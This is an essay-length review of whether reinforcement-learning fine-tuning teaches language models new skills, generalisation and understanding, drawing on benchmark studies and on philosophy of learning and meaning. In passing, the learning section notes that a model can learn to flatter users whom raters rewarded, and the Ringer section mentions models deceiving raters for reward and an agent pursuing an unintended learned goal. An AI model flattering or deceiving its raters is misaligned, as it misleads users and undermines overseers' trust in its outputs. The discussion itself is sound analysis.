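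| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9%, 22.7% | 43.3%, 52.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2%, 59.6% | 69.3%, 68.1% |

Training on mathematics made Qwen better at programming, science and planning, but worse at using tools and following instructions. Gemma's results often changed in the opposite direction. Gemma had also learned much less mathematics from the training, so it had less to carry over.

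Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain both gains and losses as changes in which strategy a model chooses. Write π₀(z | x) for the probability that the model tries strategy z on problem x before RL, and π(z | x) for the probability afterwards. In their simplified theory, training on problem x changes the choice on a new problem x′ as follows:

π(z | x′) ∝ π₀(z | x′) × [π(z | x) ÷ π₀(z | x)]^c

The exponent c measures how much the model's internal descriptions of the two problems overlap. Suppose that on both problems the model uses algebra half the time and exhaustive search the other half, and RL raises algebra to 90% on the training problem. If c is 0.5, algebra rises to 75% on the new problem. That helps if algebra works there. If only search works, the model's chance of choosing the right strategy falls from 50% to 25%, even though it is still as good at searching as before. Because the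 theory allows either outcome, the mixed results above only weakly support it.

The researchers also sorted Qwen's solutions to 240 questions by strategy, taking 16 responses per question from each model. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as the sharpening claim implies. Yet 12.7% of the RL model's responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16. On one programming question, all 16 base responses compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the RL responses used binary search, a much faster method. However, 16 responses are too few to show that a strategy is new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from a set of 16 about 44% of the time.

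Mathematics training raised coverage on at least one unfamiliar task. On BoxNet, a puzzle from the Reasoning Gym collection, Qwen's pass@1,024 rose from 34% to 51%. But on most of the mathematics tests, pass@1,024 fell after RL, as Yue and colleagues had found.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, found a clearer limit to how far the training carries over. They compared 18 published RL models with their starting versions. The models trained on mathematics, code or both gained an average of 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in programming, but lost 0.3 on questions that depend more on knowledge, such as those about law, finance and medicine. These averages combine models with very different training, so the team also ran its own experiments. RL on mathematics raised the mathematics score of a model with 1.5 billion weights by 3.1 points and lowered its other scores by 1.8.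 A Llama model with 3 billion weights gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere.

The poor results in law and medicine are not surprising, because questions in these fields often depend on particular facts, and rewards of 0 or 1 carry too little information to teach a model many of them. A way of working through problems could carry over more easily.

The best evidence that a way of working carries over comes from SFT. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on long written solutions to Countdown, the arithmetic game. The model's score rose from 14.7% to 41.7% on the 2024 AIME and from 44.1% to 53.0% on GPQA-Diamond. Training on short solutions to real mathematics problems raised the AIME score only to 17.0%. The long solutions contained backtracking and checking, which are useful in many subjects.

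Ren and colleagues also found that SFT on long mathematics solutions first damaged performance in other subjects and then improved it, so studies that stop training early can make SFT look worse than it is. The same data worked less well on weaker base models, which tended to show surface fit, copying the length of the solutions without solving more problems. Even in Qwen, the game may have brought out habits learned in earlier training, much as an opening word did for Olmo.

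### When the puzzle gets longer

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested models on four puzzles, keeping the rules of each fixed while making the puzzles longer. One was Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves. The team tested o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model distilled from R1.

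On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models led, even when the ordinary models could use the same number of tokens over repeated attempts. Beyond a certain size, every model scored close to zero. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm did not help. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, took the results as further proof that such models cannot reason reliably beyond their training data.

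*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply drafted largely by Claude Opus, objects that the test confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. A Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves, and the models could use only 64,000 tokens, fewer than two per move. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. According to the reply's abstract on Hugging Face, several models did well on large Tower of Hanoi puzzles when they could write a program to generate the moves. A commenter there asks how anyone could distinguish this from reciting a textbook. Goedecke, a blogger, uses the models' familiarity with the puzzle against Apple, arguing that the algorithm appears so often in training data that supplying it again could hardly help.

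Small errors can also make accuracy collapse suddenly as puzzles get longer. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will solve the puzzle 88% of the time with 7 disks, 36% with 10 and 2% with 12. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested a more careful version of this idea. The researchers shuffled the labels on the disks, so that a memorised solution would not work, and asked for a growing number of moves. Accuracy fell along the curve expected from accumulating random errors. Such errors could therefore explain the collapse without a sudden breakdown in reasoning, though they don't explain why the models in Apple's study wrote less on harder puzzles.

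Tal Linzen of New York University and Google, whose laboratory published results similar to Apple's, told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should apply an algorithm reliably whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. Unreliability is a real fault, but it doesn't mean the models learned only style, and style is a poor explanation for the reasoning models' lead on puzzles of medium difficulty.

Most published tests cover models older than GPT-5.5, so they can't be used to check Bubeck's statement that newer ones no longer fail this way. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which used nine puzzles and included GPT-5 Pro, again describes a sharp collapse. On *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), a set of logic puzzles, models released before late 2024 solved almost nothing, while the best score had reached 27%. GPT-5.2 solved 81 times as many puzzles at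 its highest reasoning setting as it did without reasoning, even though 35% of requests at that setting failed before returning an answer. These gains coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, but pretraining also improved over the same period.

### Right answers from unintended rules

In all of these puzzles, the prompt states the rules. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) instead shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Beger, Yi and colleagues tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC, a set of 480 simple puzzles of this type, and asked each model to state its rule as well as its answer (*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, 2025).

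With the grids written out as numbers, o3 solved 76% of the puzzles, and people solved 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or that fitted the examples in an unintended way, compared with about 7% for people.

One puzzle calls for removing the top and bottom shapes. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. This fits every example, but the colour numbers are arbitrary labels, and the rule gave the wrong answer on the new grid.

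The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because people saw pictures while o3 saw numbers, and about 19% of the rules people gave for correct answers could not be classified. Most of o3's correct answers also came with the intended rule. The pattern reversed when o3 received pictures, as it stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29%. A score can therefore either understate or overstate what a model has grasped.

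Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, checked whether newer models apply a rule consistently. They made 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. Qwen3.5-27B, the best open model they tested, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. Some of these failures must come from partial or mistaken rules. Others may be slips, since a model that had the right rule and drew each grid correctly 90% of the time would get all ten right in only 35% of puzzles.

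The model's internal states suggest that it does more than match patterns of colour. After it read the examples, its representations of two puzzles with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving a shape, were more alike than those of two puzzles with different operations in 73% of comparisons. Chance would give 50%. The figure hardly changed when Mondorf and colleagues compared only puzzles that looked similar. They have not shown that the model uses this information to solve the puzzles.

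Stronger models still struggle when they have to discover the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which GPT-5.5 noticed that movements were mirrored but then drifted into comparisons with Tetris and Frogger. Opus 4.7 tended to settle early on a wrong theory. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* notes that at least two people without special training had solved each of the 135 games.

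None of these studies shows whether RL caused the shortcuts. Beger and colleagues found that models without reasoning training, such as GPT-4o, scored far lower than o3, so the shortcuts may be left over from a weakness that was once larger.

### New theorems

An open problem in mathematics is unfamiliar in a stronger sense, because there is no known solution to memorise. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine, it was a general-purpose reasoning model and solved the problem in one shot.

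Reasoning models had already won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with new problems each year. Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao also used AI to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. The improvements are stronger evidence than the rediscoveries, because a known solution may have been in the AI system's training data.

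The style claim cannot explain a new proof, because text that only resembles a proof will fail at the first invalid step. Approximate retrieval is a better explanation, since a new proof can combine known methods. But a system that retrieves and combines methods well enough to solve a famous open problem has an important ability, even if we call that ability retrieval.

It is much harder to say how much of this ability came from RL. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that the strongest reasoning models often work inside ordinary software that guides them and checks their output. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, for example, relies on Lean, a tool that checks every step of a proof.

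Checking every step can make up for a lot of errors, as it did for the scattershot model, but only if something has already divided the proof into the right steps. Lean can confirm that a step is valid, but not that it helps prove the theorem.

The model apparently produced the unit distance proof without such help. When Quanta Magazine asked whether Lean had verified the model's results along the way, Bubeck replied that people don't use Lean when they reason, and credited the model's chain of thought. Laboratories typically use RL to train models to write chains of thought, so his account suggests that RL mattered, though he did not say how far the model would have got without it.

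To find out whether RL helps a model solve an unfamiliar problem, a laboratory would have to test the model from before and after RL on that problem, with the same tools, guidance and number of attempts. Outsiders can't do this with commercial models. Knowing how much computing RL used wouldn't answer the question either, since a short stage of training can have a large effect.

Mathematics is also where one would expect RL to work best. A proof is either valid or not, so developers can reward exactly what they want and produce new training problems in large numbers. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence about what RL can do in law or medicine, where answers are much harder to check reliably.

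## Does RL fine-tuning count as learning?

Someone can accept that RL made a model better at mathematics and still deny that the model learned anything. This denial is hard to assess without a definition of learning, and there are many. Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026), in *Learning*, cite a count of more than 50 definitions across psychology, neuroscience, behavioural ecology and computer science, and note that several handbooks on learning have given up defining it. In the dispute over RL, people mostly use "learning" to mean better performance, a lasting change in behaviour, or a gain in knowledge or skill.

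### Better performance

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave a widely used definition of learning in 1997. As Imperial College London's *Definitions of Machine Learning* quotes it, a program learns from experience if that experience improves its performance on a class of tasks, according to some measure. In RLVR, the experience is the scored responses from training. The tasks might be competition mathematics problems, and the measure might be the share of new problems that the model solves on its first attempt. Qwen3-4B-Base nearly doubled its AIME score after RL, so it learned by this definition.

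Under Mitchell's definition, a program learns if its performance on a set of tasks, as measured by P, improves with experience, so the answer can depend on the choice of P. In Yue and colleagues' own training run, Qwen2.5-7B got better at solving new problems in one attempt but worse at solving them within 256 attempts, so it learned by the first measure but not by the second.

Mitchell's definition is also very loose. Even the gains that Qwen2.5-Math-7B made from random rewards, which contained no information about mathematics, seem to count as learning under it. A critic can fairly say that meeting this definition doesn't prove much.

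### A lasting change in behaviour

Psychologists pay more attention to what caused the change. De Houwer, Barnes-Holmes and Moors write in *What is learning?* (2013) that most textbooks define learning as a change in behaviour due to experience. They find this too broad, because a loud bang briefly changes an animal's behaviour and few people would call that learning. Many psychologists therefore add that the change must last. *Learning in Plants* also excludes temporary fluctuations.

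De Houwer and colleagues prefer to define learning as a change in an organism's behaviour that results from regularities in its environment. A regularity is anything more than a single stimulus at a single moment, such as food that repeatedly follows the press of a lever. Their example is the grip reflex of newborn babies, which disappears with age. The baby has learned if the reflex disappears because people have touched its palm many times, but not if it disappears because the brain matures on a genetic schedule.

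To test whether a model's gains come from the link between what it writes and the score it gets, researchers can break that link by giving random rewards. This is similar to checking that a dog salivates at a light because the light was paired with food, by presenting both just as often but unpaired. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved even with random rewards, so its gains from correct rewards may come partly from practice on mathematics problems in general. Olmo 3 got worse with random rewards, so this doubt doesn't apply to every model.

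The clearest case of learning in this sense, though one of the least impressive, comes from Clay and colleagues. They rewarded a small model for one film quotation, and it came to write the line almost every time. This is hard to explain except by the link between the line and the reward. Psychologists call this kind of change operant conditioning when it happens in an animal.

De Houwer and colleagues point out that the change doesn't have to be an improvement. A model that comes to flatter users because raters liked flattery has learned to flatter them. The change also lasts until someone alters the weights again.

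RL fails one condition of the definition by De Houwer and colleagues, which is that the learner must be a living organism. This condition excludes every machine, however it is trained, so it isn't an objection to RL in particular. De Houwer and Sean Hughes later dropped it in *Learning in Individual Organisms, Genes, Machines, and Groups* (2022).

Other psychologists define learning by a change inside the animal, partly because of an experiment that Tolman and Honzik published in 1930. Rats that explored a maze without food showed no sign of learning, but when food appeared later, they were quicker to learn where it was. *Multiple definitions of learning* (2015) accordingly describes learning as a structured updating of a system based on new information, which can happen in a machine as well as in a brain.

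De Houwer and colleagues object that nobody knows exactly which change to look for inside an animal. This is less of a problem for language models, because developers can compare every weight before and after training, even if they can't say what most of the changes do. RL with correct rewards meets this definition, since the scores contain information about which responses were right.

### Knowledge and skill

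Everyday usage is closer to the Oxford Languages definition that Lövdén and colleagues quote, "the acquisition of knowledge or skills through study, experience, or being taught." RLVR is a poor way to gain factual knowledge because a right-or-wrong reward carries little information.

Reinforcement learning is much better at teaching skills. Suppose a tennis player lands one serve in ten and, after a summer of practice, lands nine in ten. She could already hit a good serve before the summer, but we would still say she had learned something. Much of learning a skill is becoming reliable at something one could already do occasionally. So even if the sharpening claim is entirely correct, it doesn't show that no learning takes place.

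We also expect a skill to work in new circumstances, and how well skills transfer varies a lot between RL runs. For example, RL on mathematics improved Qwen's programming but hardly changed Gemma's. In the weakest cases, a model may learn only to put its answer inside a tag, which is useful but isn't a mathematical skill.

Lövdén and colleagues avoid the dictionary definition's word "experience" because it suggests awareness, and they think few people would accept that computers experience anything. They propose that a system learns when it processes information from its environment in a way that changes its properties, its possible behaviour and its reactions to that same information. Someone who has learned that Paris is the capital of France reacts differently on hearing it again. Similarly, after RL a model responds differently to a question it was trained on.

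Lövdén and colleagues also note that learning is possible without awareness. A critic can answer that a person who learns something without being aware of it is still a conscious being, and that only conscious beings learn. This position is coherent, but it makes the experiments on RL irrelevant, because a model that proved a hundred new theorems after RL would still not have learned anything unless it was conscious.

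### Is training a kind of evolution?

Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro want to give up the word "learning" because of a dispute over whether children need an inborn grammar. Some researchers argue that they may not, since language models acquire grammar from text alone. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro reply that training a model resembles the evolution of a species more than the development of a child, so it tells us little about how children acquire language.

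They rely on a hierarchy of creatures that the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the "Tower of Generate and Test". He set it out in two books, published in 1995 and 1996, as Godfrey-Smith (2025) recounts in *Towers and Trees*. At each level, creatures have another way to produce options and keep the ones that work.

| Creature | How it adapts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Natural selection, across generations | A spider that spins a web by instinct |
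| Skinnerian | Trial and error during its own life | A rat that learns its way through a maze |
| Popperian | Testing options in its head before acting | A person who rehearses a difficult conversation |
| Gregorian | Using tools from its culture, above all language | A scientist who uses mathematical notation |

Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro place language models on the bottom rung, comparing their training to natural selection. The population is every possible setting of the weights, and the environment is the training text. A setting survives if it predicts the text well, and each gradient step is a small mutation. RLHF adds a second layer of selection, which they liken to sexual selection. They also point to the scale of the training data, noting that a person would need about 2,855 years to read GPT-3's.

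Their paper is mostly about pretraining, and the comparison with evolution is weaker for RL. They define evolution as blind variation and selection in populations across generations. A gradient step isn't blind, because the software computes which changes to the weights would make rewarded responses more likely. In a model with 7 billion weights, a random change of the same size as an exact gradient step would typically have about a hundred-thousandth of the step's effect on the average reward. Real RL gradients are noisy, which narrows this gap, but the basic policy gradient still points toward higher reward on average.

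Ordinary RL fine-tuning repeatedly changes one set of weights, so it also lacks a population in the usual sense. An evolutionary algorithm keeps many altered copies of the model, discards those that score badly and makes new copies from the rest.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, considers the lack of fresh variation in standard training a weakness. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he explains that training starts with random weights and then uses up the variety they provide. His group's algorithm, continual backprop, keeps adding units with random weights for training to test. There would be less need for this if gradient steps supplied variation as mutations do.

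The argument from scale also looks different for RL, because the amount of practice can fit within a human lifetime. Training the 13-parameter adapter took 90,000 responses to school mathematics problems. Someone who did one problem a minute for eight hours a day would finish that many in about six months. At the same rate, one pass through the *DeepSeekMath* questions, with 64 responses to each, would take about 53 years.

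There is real selection in RL, but it takes place among responses. Biologists describe how selection changes the share of each type in a population with the replicator equation:

new share = old share × fitness ÷ average fitness

The formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty has exactly this form, with exp(reward ÷ β) as the fitness and Z as the average fitness. Korbak and colleagues pointed out that it also has the form of Bayes's rule. We therefore can't tell from the mathematics whether RL is more like evolution or more like revising a belief given evidence.

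Trial-and-error learning in animals is a kind of selection too. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro themselves call it evolution in miniature, "compressed into the lifetime of a single organism". *Some different ways to think* describes Dennett's Skinnerian creatures as those whose behaviour keeps changing during their lives through trial, reward and punishment. This description fits RL fine-tuning well, since the training adjusts the weights of the same model that made the attempts.

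Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro deny that language models are Skinnerian, partly because, they argue, a model is not an agent that receives rewards for its actions. This is fair for pretraining, where the model predicts text that people wrote, but in RL the model's own responses determine how it changes.

They could reply that each update creates a new generation, since they call updates "micro-generational" steps. But practice also changes an animal's brain, and nobody regards a dog as a new generation after obedience training. One could also accept their account of pretraining and treat RL as something that happens during the evolved creature's life.

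De Houwer could call RL fine-tuning both learning and fitting text to a reward. In the Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research*, he suggests that evolution could be a form of learning, with the species as the system that learns.

### Does a model ever get its reward?

In *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, Ringer (2022) criticises the usual comparison between RL and training a dog. A dog that likes biscuits learns to sit because sitting brings biscuits. A language model gets nothing comparable, since the reward is only a multiplier in the calculation that changes its weights. Ringer says RL is more like asking 100 dogs to sit, breeding from those that do and killing the others.

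Ringer is mainly concerned with what models want. People often argue that a model will deceive its raters to get more reward, which assumes that it wants reward. Ringer replies that RL selects whatever produced high-scoring behaviour. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent still went right, because "go to the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in training.

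This correction is useful, but it concerns what a model acquires from RL and doesn't imply that the model acquires nothing. The CoinRun agent learned to go right, which its developers hadn't intended. Ringer also writes of "any learned goal" that RL might produce.

The comparison with 100 dogs is also misleading because, in Ringer's own list of the steps in RL, gradient descent alters the parameters of one model after it has made a number of attempts. A closer comparison would be one dog and a surgeon who adjusts its brain after each attempt to strengthen whatever made it sit.

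Ringer's post builds on *Reward is not the optimization target*, which suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater". Suppose a person presses a button whenever an AI puts trash in a can. The resulting update strengthens the rules in the AI's own network that led to its action, such as grabbing trash when it appears near the centre of its view.

A reader's comment on *Models Don't "Get Reward"* adds that RL can't select every model that would score well. If the models close to the current one all get low rewards, training has no path to a better one further away. Both evolution and learning have this limitation, so it doesn't help us decide which of them better describes RL.

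Unlike an ordinary dog, the dog with the surgeon never senses a reward. This wouldn't necessarily matter to De Houwer and colleagues, who ask only whether a regularity in the environment caused the change in behaviour. The definition from Lövdén and colleagues is harder to apply because it requires the learner to process the information, and a language model processes its scores only in combination with the training software.

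In an animal, the neurons that signal a reward are also separate from many of the connections that change in response, but both are in one body. One can say that the model learned, or that the whole training system learned and stored the result in the model, and the model's abilities are the same either way.

### Memory between attempts

Another objection is that learning requires a memory that lasts from one attempt to the next. Ringer imagines training from the model's point of view as waking up with no memories, taking some actions, falling unconscious and waking again with none. If the model remembers none of its attempts, one might conclude that only the engineers watching the results are learning.

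Learning requires something to last between attempts, but it needn't be a memory of them. In 1953, a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, known in research as H.M., to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could form almost no new memories of events. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days and kept his progress from one day to the next, so it would be strange to deny that he learned the task, even though each day he had no memory of having done it before.

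Practice had changed Molaison's brain, and RL changes a model's weights. In both cases the change preserves the improvement without any record of the practice sessions. The comparison addresses only the objection about memory, since Molaison was conscious, could see his mistakes as he made them, and still had many memories from before the operation.

### Goals and experience

Sutton himself objects to calling language models learners. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that learning from experience means doing things and seeing what happens, whereas a language model learns from examples of what a person did in some situation. He thinks a language model has no goal, because predicting the next token doesn't influence the world, and that without a goal there is no right thing to say.

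Patel replied that people also learn a great deal by imitation. Young hunters in the Arctic, for example, have to copy their elders, because nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal and prepare the meat safely. Sutton accepted this but considers imitation a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that people share with other animals.

Sutton's objections apply much better to pretraining and SFT than to RL. He told Patel that in reinforcement learning, the right thing to do is whatever gets reward. When Patel brought up models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton conceded that in mathematics "they can have a goal to find the proof". He describes a child's learning as trying things and seeing what happens, which is closer to RL than to any earlier stage of training.

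A system can also gather a lot of this kind of experience. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more while interacting with a proof checker.

Sutton's account of what animals learn from experience is more of a problem for RL. He says an animal learns from everything it senses, and reward is only a small part of that. It learns to predict what its actions will lead to and adjusts when something surprises it. In RLVR, if a program fails one of its tests, the update usually makes that program less likely, but a score of 0 doesn't show which test failed or why.

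A model that uses tools may see an error message and learn to respond to it better. But the policy gradient changes only the probabilities of what the model wrote, so it doesn't directly train the model to predict the message. By Sutton's standard, then, RL fine-tuning is a limited kind of learning from experience, because it teaches a model how to act more than how to predict the results.

Sutton also argues that nothing in gradient descent makes a network generalise well, and that when one does, it is because researchers kept adjusting the system until it did. The mixed results on whether training carries over to other subjects give this some support. But a network that generalises badly has still learned, even if it has learned badly, just as an animal that can find food in only one maze has still learned that maze.

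### Frozen weights

Developers usually stop changing a model's weights before they release it. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that all learning is continual and that a language model doesn't learn while it talks to people, because "the weights never change". Khurram Javed, his former student and business partner, doesn't mind how much pretraining and post-training developers do, and objects only that the model can't learn afterwards.

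This is a good reason to say that a released model is no longer learning, but it doesn't show that the model never learned. A person who learned to ride a bicycle at seven and hasn't improved since still learned to ride it. The interview's subtitle, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, also implies that the models were learning before.

The objection does identify a large difference between these models and animals. If a user mentions that a client hates phone calls, the model can use this for the rest of the conversation. Javed describes this as a change in the model's state, not its weights. The change is lost when the conversation ends unless software saves the information and puts it back into the model's input later, so adaptation within a conversation does not on its own meet the requirement that learning should last.

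Javed contrasts this with people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can relearn how by watching their feet. A model with frozen weights can't rebuild a basic skill this way.

Some developers keep training their models after release. Javed's example is the coding company Cursor, which updates the weights of its Tab model and, he thinks, its Composer model with data from many users at once. He considers this inefficient because an individual user can't teach such a model something specific to their own work. But updating a whole network on one example at a time would damage much of what it had learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton believes that better algorithms can cure this. If he is right, frozen weights are a limitation of current methods rather than a necessary feature of RL on language models.

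### Which disagreements are about the word?

RL fine-tuning meets Mitchell's definition of learning when the rewards are informative and performance improves. It also meets the psychological definition if that definition is extended to machines. In the everyday sense, it mostly teaches skills, and some runs teach far more than others. It doesn't meet definitions that require a living organism, or presumably those that require a conscious one. It doesn't meet Sutton's either, because he doesn't count a separate training phase as learning in the full sense. Fitting text to a reward can therefore count as learning by the standards psychologists already apply to animals.

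Some of the remaining disagreements are only about words. Two people can agree on how the software changes the weights and on what the model can do before and after, while one calls the process evolution and the other calls it learning. No experiment could show who is right, or whether the learner is the model or the whole training system. The choice of words may still matter to linguists who want to draw conclusions about children.

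Sutton's objections lead to two predictions about how models behave, which researchers can test without first agreeing on a definition of learning. First, a released model may well repeat a mistake that a user corrected the day before, unless someone has saved the correction or retrained the model. Second, if training on scores teaches a model little about what its actions lead to, the model should do worse when it has to predict consequences it has never read about.

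## Can training on rewards produce understanding?

People can learn to do something without understanding it. Henry Molaison got better at tracing a star in a mirror, but the practice didn't teach him how mirrors work. RL fine-tuning could likewise count as learning and still leave a model without any understanding. Whether the model understands anything depends on what understanding is, and people in this dispute use at least three different accounts of it.

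### Three accounts of understanding

Suppose a model writes that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain.

On the performance account, the model understands this if it reliably answers questions about boiling, including unfamiliar ones. The Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone, is the best-known test of this kind. Rapaport (2026) notes in *Has AI Succeeded?* that some people think language models have passed it and still deny that the models are intelligent. If performance is enough, RL has already improved some models' understanding of mathematics, though a model can still fail often when a familiar rule changes, as in the card game.

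However, performing well may not be enough for understanding. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table. It could answer as well as a person, but few people would say it understood anything.

On the connection account, understanding means grasping how facts depend on one another. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) traces this idea through the work of several philosophers, including Wittgenstein, who described understanding as "seeing connections". Someone who understands boiling knows that water boils at a lower temperature when air pressure is lower, and can work out that pasta takes longer to cook on a mountain and less time in a pressure cooker. To understand boiling in this sense after RL, a model would need internal states that represent pressure and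 temperature and affect each other in the right way.

On the reference account, the word "water" has to be about water, not only connected to other words, so a model would need some suitable relation to water itself. The best-known arguments that models understand nothing are mostly about this third requirement.

### The Chinese Room

Searle wrote *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) in response to software by Roger Schank that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets a burnt one and storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer no, although the story doesn't include that detail.

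Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back, and he identifies the symbols only by their shapes. Without his knowing it, the batches contain a story and questions about it, and the symbols he returns are the answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers look like a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of them. He does everything a computer would do if it ran the rules as a program, so he concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

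Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded people as a kind of machine. He thought understanding depends on the causal powers of the brain, and that a program has none of these powers just by being a program.

If Searle is right, RL makes no difference to whether a model understands. Changing the model's weights would only give the man in the room a new rulebook. Even the training could happen inside the room. The man would get a slip with a number on it after each answer, and further rules would tell him how to use the number to revise the rulebook. After a million slips his answers might be much better, but he still couldn't read Chinese. The argument applies equally to rules from a programmer, from text prediction and from rewards, and no improvement in a model's answers could count against it.

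The usual objection to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man in the room is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replies that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The system would then be part of him, so if he doesn't understand Chinese, neither does the system.

This last step is doubtful, because part of a person can do things that the person isn't aware of. For example, cells in the visual cortex detect edges in people who have never heard of edge detection. Searle adds that the Chinese-speaking part would know only that one squiggle follows another, whereas the English-speaking part knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. But the dispute is over whether the Chinese-speaking part knows more than that. Searle makes a similar complaint about his critics, saying that their only reason to credit the system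 with understanding is that it gives good answers. The thought experiment is a strong reason not to treat good answers as proof of understanding, but a weaker reason to think that no program could understand.

Searle also considered a robot with a camera and motors. He argued that the man inside would just receive more symbols, without knowing that some came from a camera. He would presumably say the same about a language model that runs programs and reads the error messages.

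### Form and meaning

Bender and Koller's argument is more specific to language models. They distinguish the form of language, such as letters or sounds, from its meaning, and argue that a system can't learn meaning from form alone. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells Bender and Koller's main example. Two people stranded on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers both people. It has never seen a coconut or a tree, so the signals for them seem to mean nothing to it.

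Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail if someone asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that language models often give plausible answers to such questions. In their version of the story, the castaways may never notice the switch. But the failure was only supposed to be a symptom that the octopus's signals lack meaning, and they could lack it even if its answers were perfect.

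The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argues in *ChatGPT, Language and Symbol Grounding* that this is the symbol grounding problem, which he described in 1990. His example was someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more symbols and never to the things they refer to.

RL changes the octopus's situation. Suppose a castaway builds the catapult as instructed, then sends one click if it throws the coconut and nothing if it collapses. The octopus gradually comes to favour instructions that get clicks, so its instructions now depend on how wood and coconuts behave, as well as on what castaways usually write. Some think this kind of dependence is what gives a signal its meaning. But one could say that the octopus still has access only to form, because a click is only a signal. Searle would say that the click adds nothing,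 just as the camera added nothing.

### Does meaning require intentions?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, base their argument on speakers' intentions. Suppose Sita mistakes a baseball bat in a window for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and assumes she means that, which would make her statement true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to call the statement false, because she meant the animal. If so, her intention helps determine what her words mean, even when her listeners interpret them differently.

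Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment. Her intention requires only that the animal concept led her to speak, not that she consciously thought about language. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this an implicit intention. They argue that a language model can't have one, partly because it encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever meaning applies. In their view, it also learns only to predict tokens, and human feedback merely helps to determine the "correct" continuation.

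In current language models, the list of numbers for "bat" is the same in every sentence only when it enters the network. Later layers combine it with information from earlier words, so the internal state differs between a sentence about caves and one about baseball. RL fine-tuning doesn't reward a model for matching a dataset, and it can make the model more likely to write an unusual program that works than a common one that doesn't.

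These corrections don't prove that a model has intentions, but by Hattiangadi and Schoubye's definition, it would have something like an implicit intention if an internal state that represented the animal led it to write "bat". Brauer and colleagues copied internal states between problems and showed that they affect what models write. The argument therefore depends on whether those states represent anything, so it can't settle the question of reference by itself.

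Some philosophers think a model's words can get their meaning from the people who use them. In an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt from Mandelkern and Linzen, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, but when Lucy repeats the mistake she is still talking about Peano, even though she knows nothing else about him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model can refer to Peano in the same way, because it got the name from text in which people used it to refer to him.

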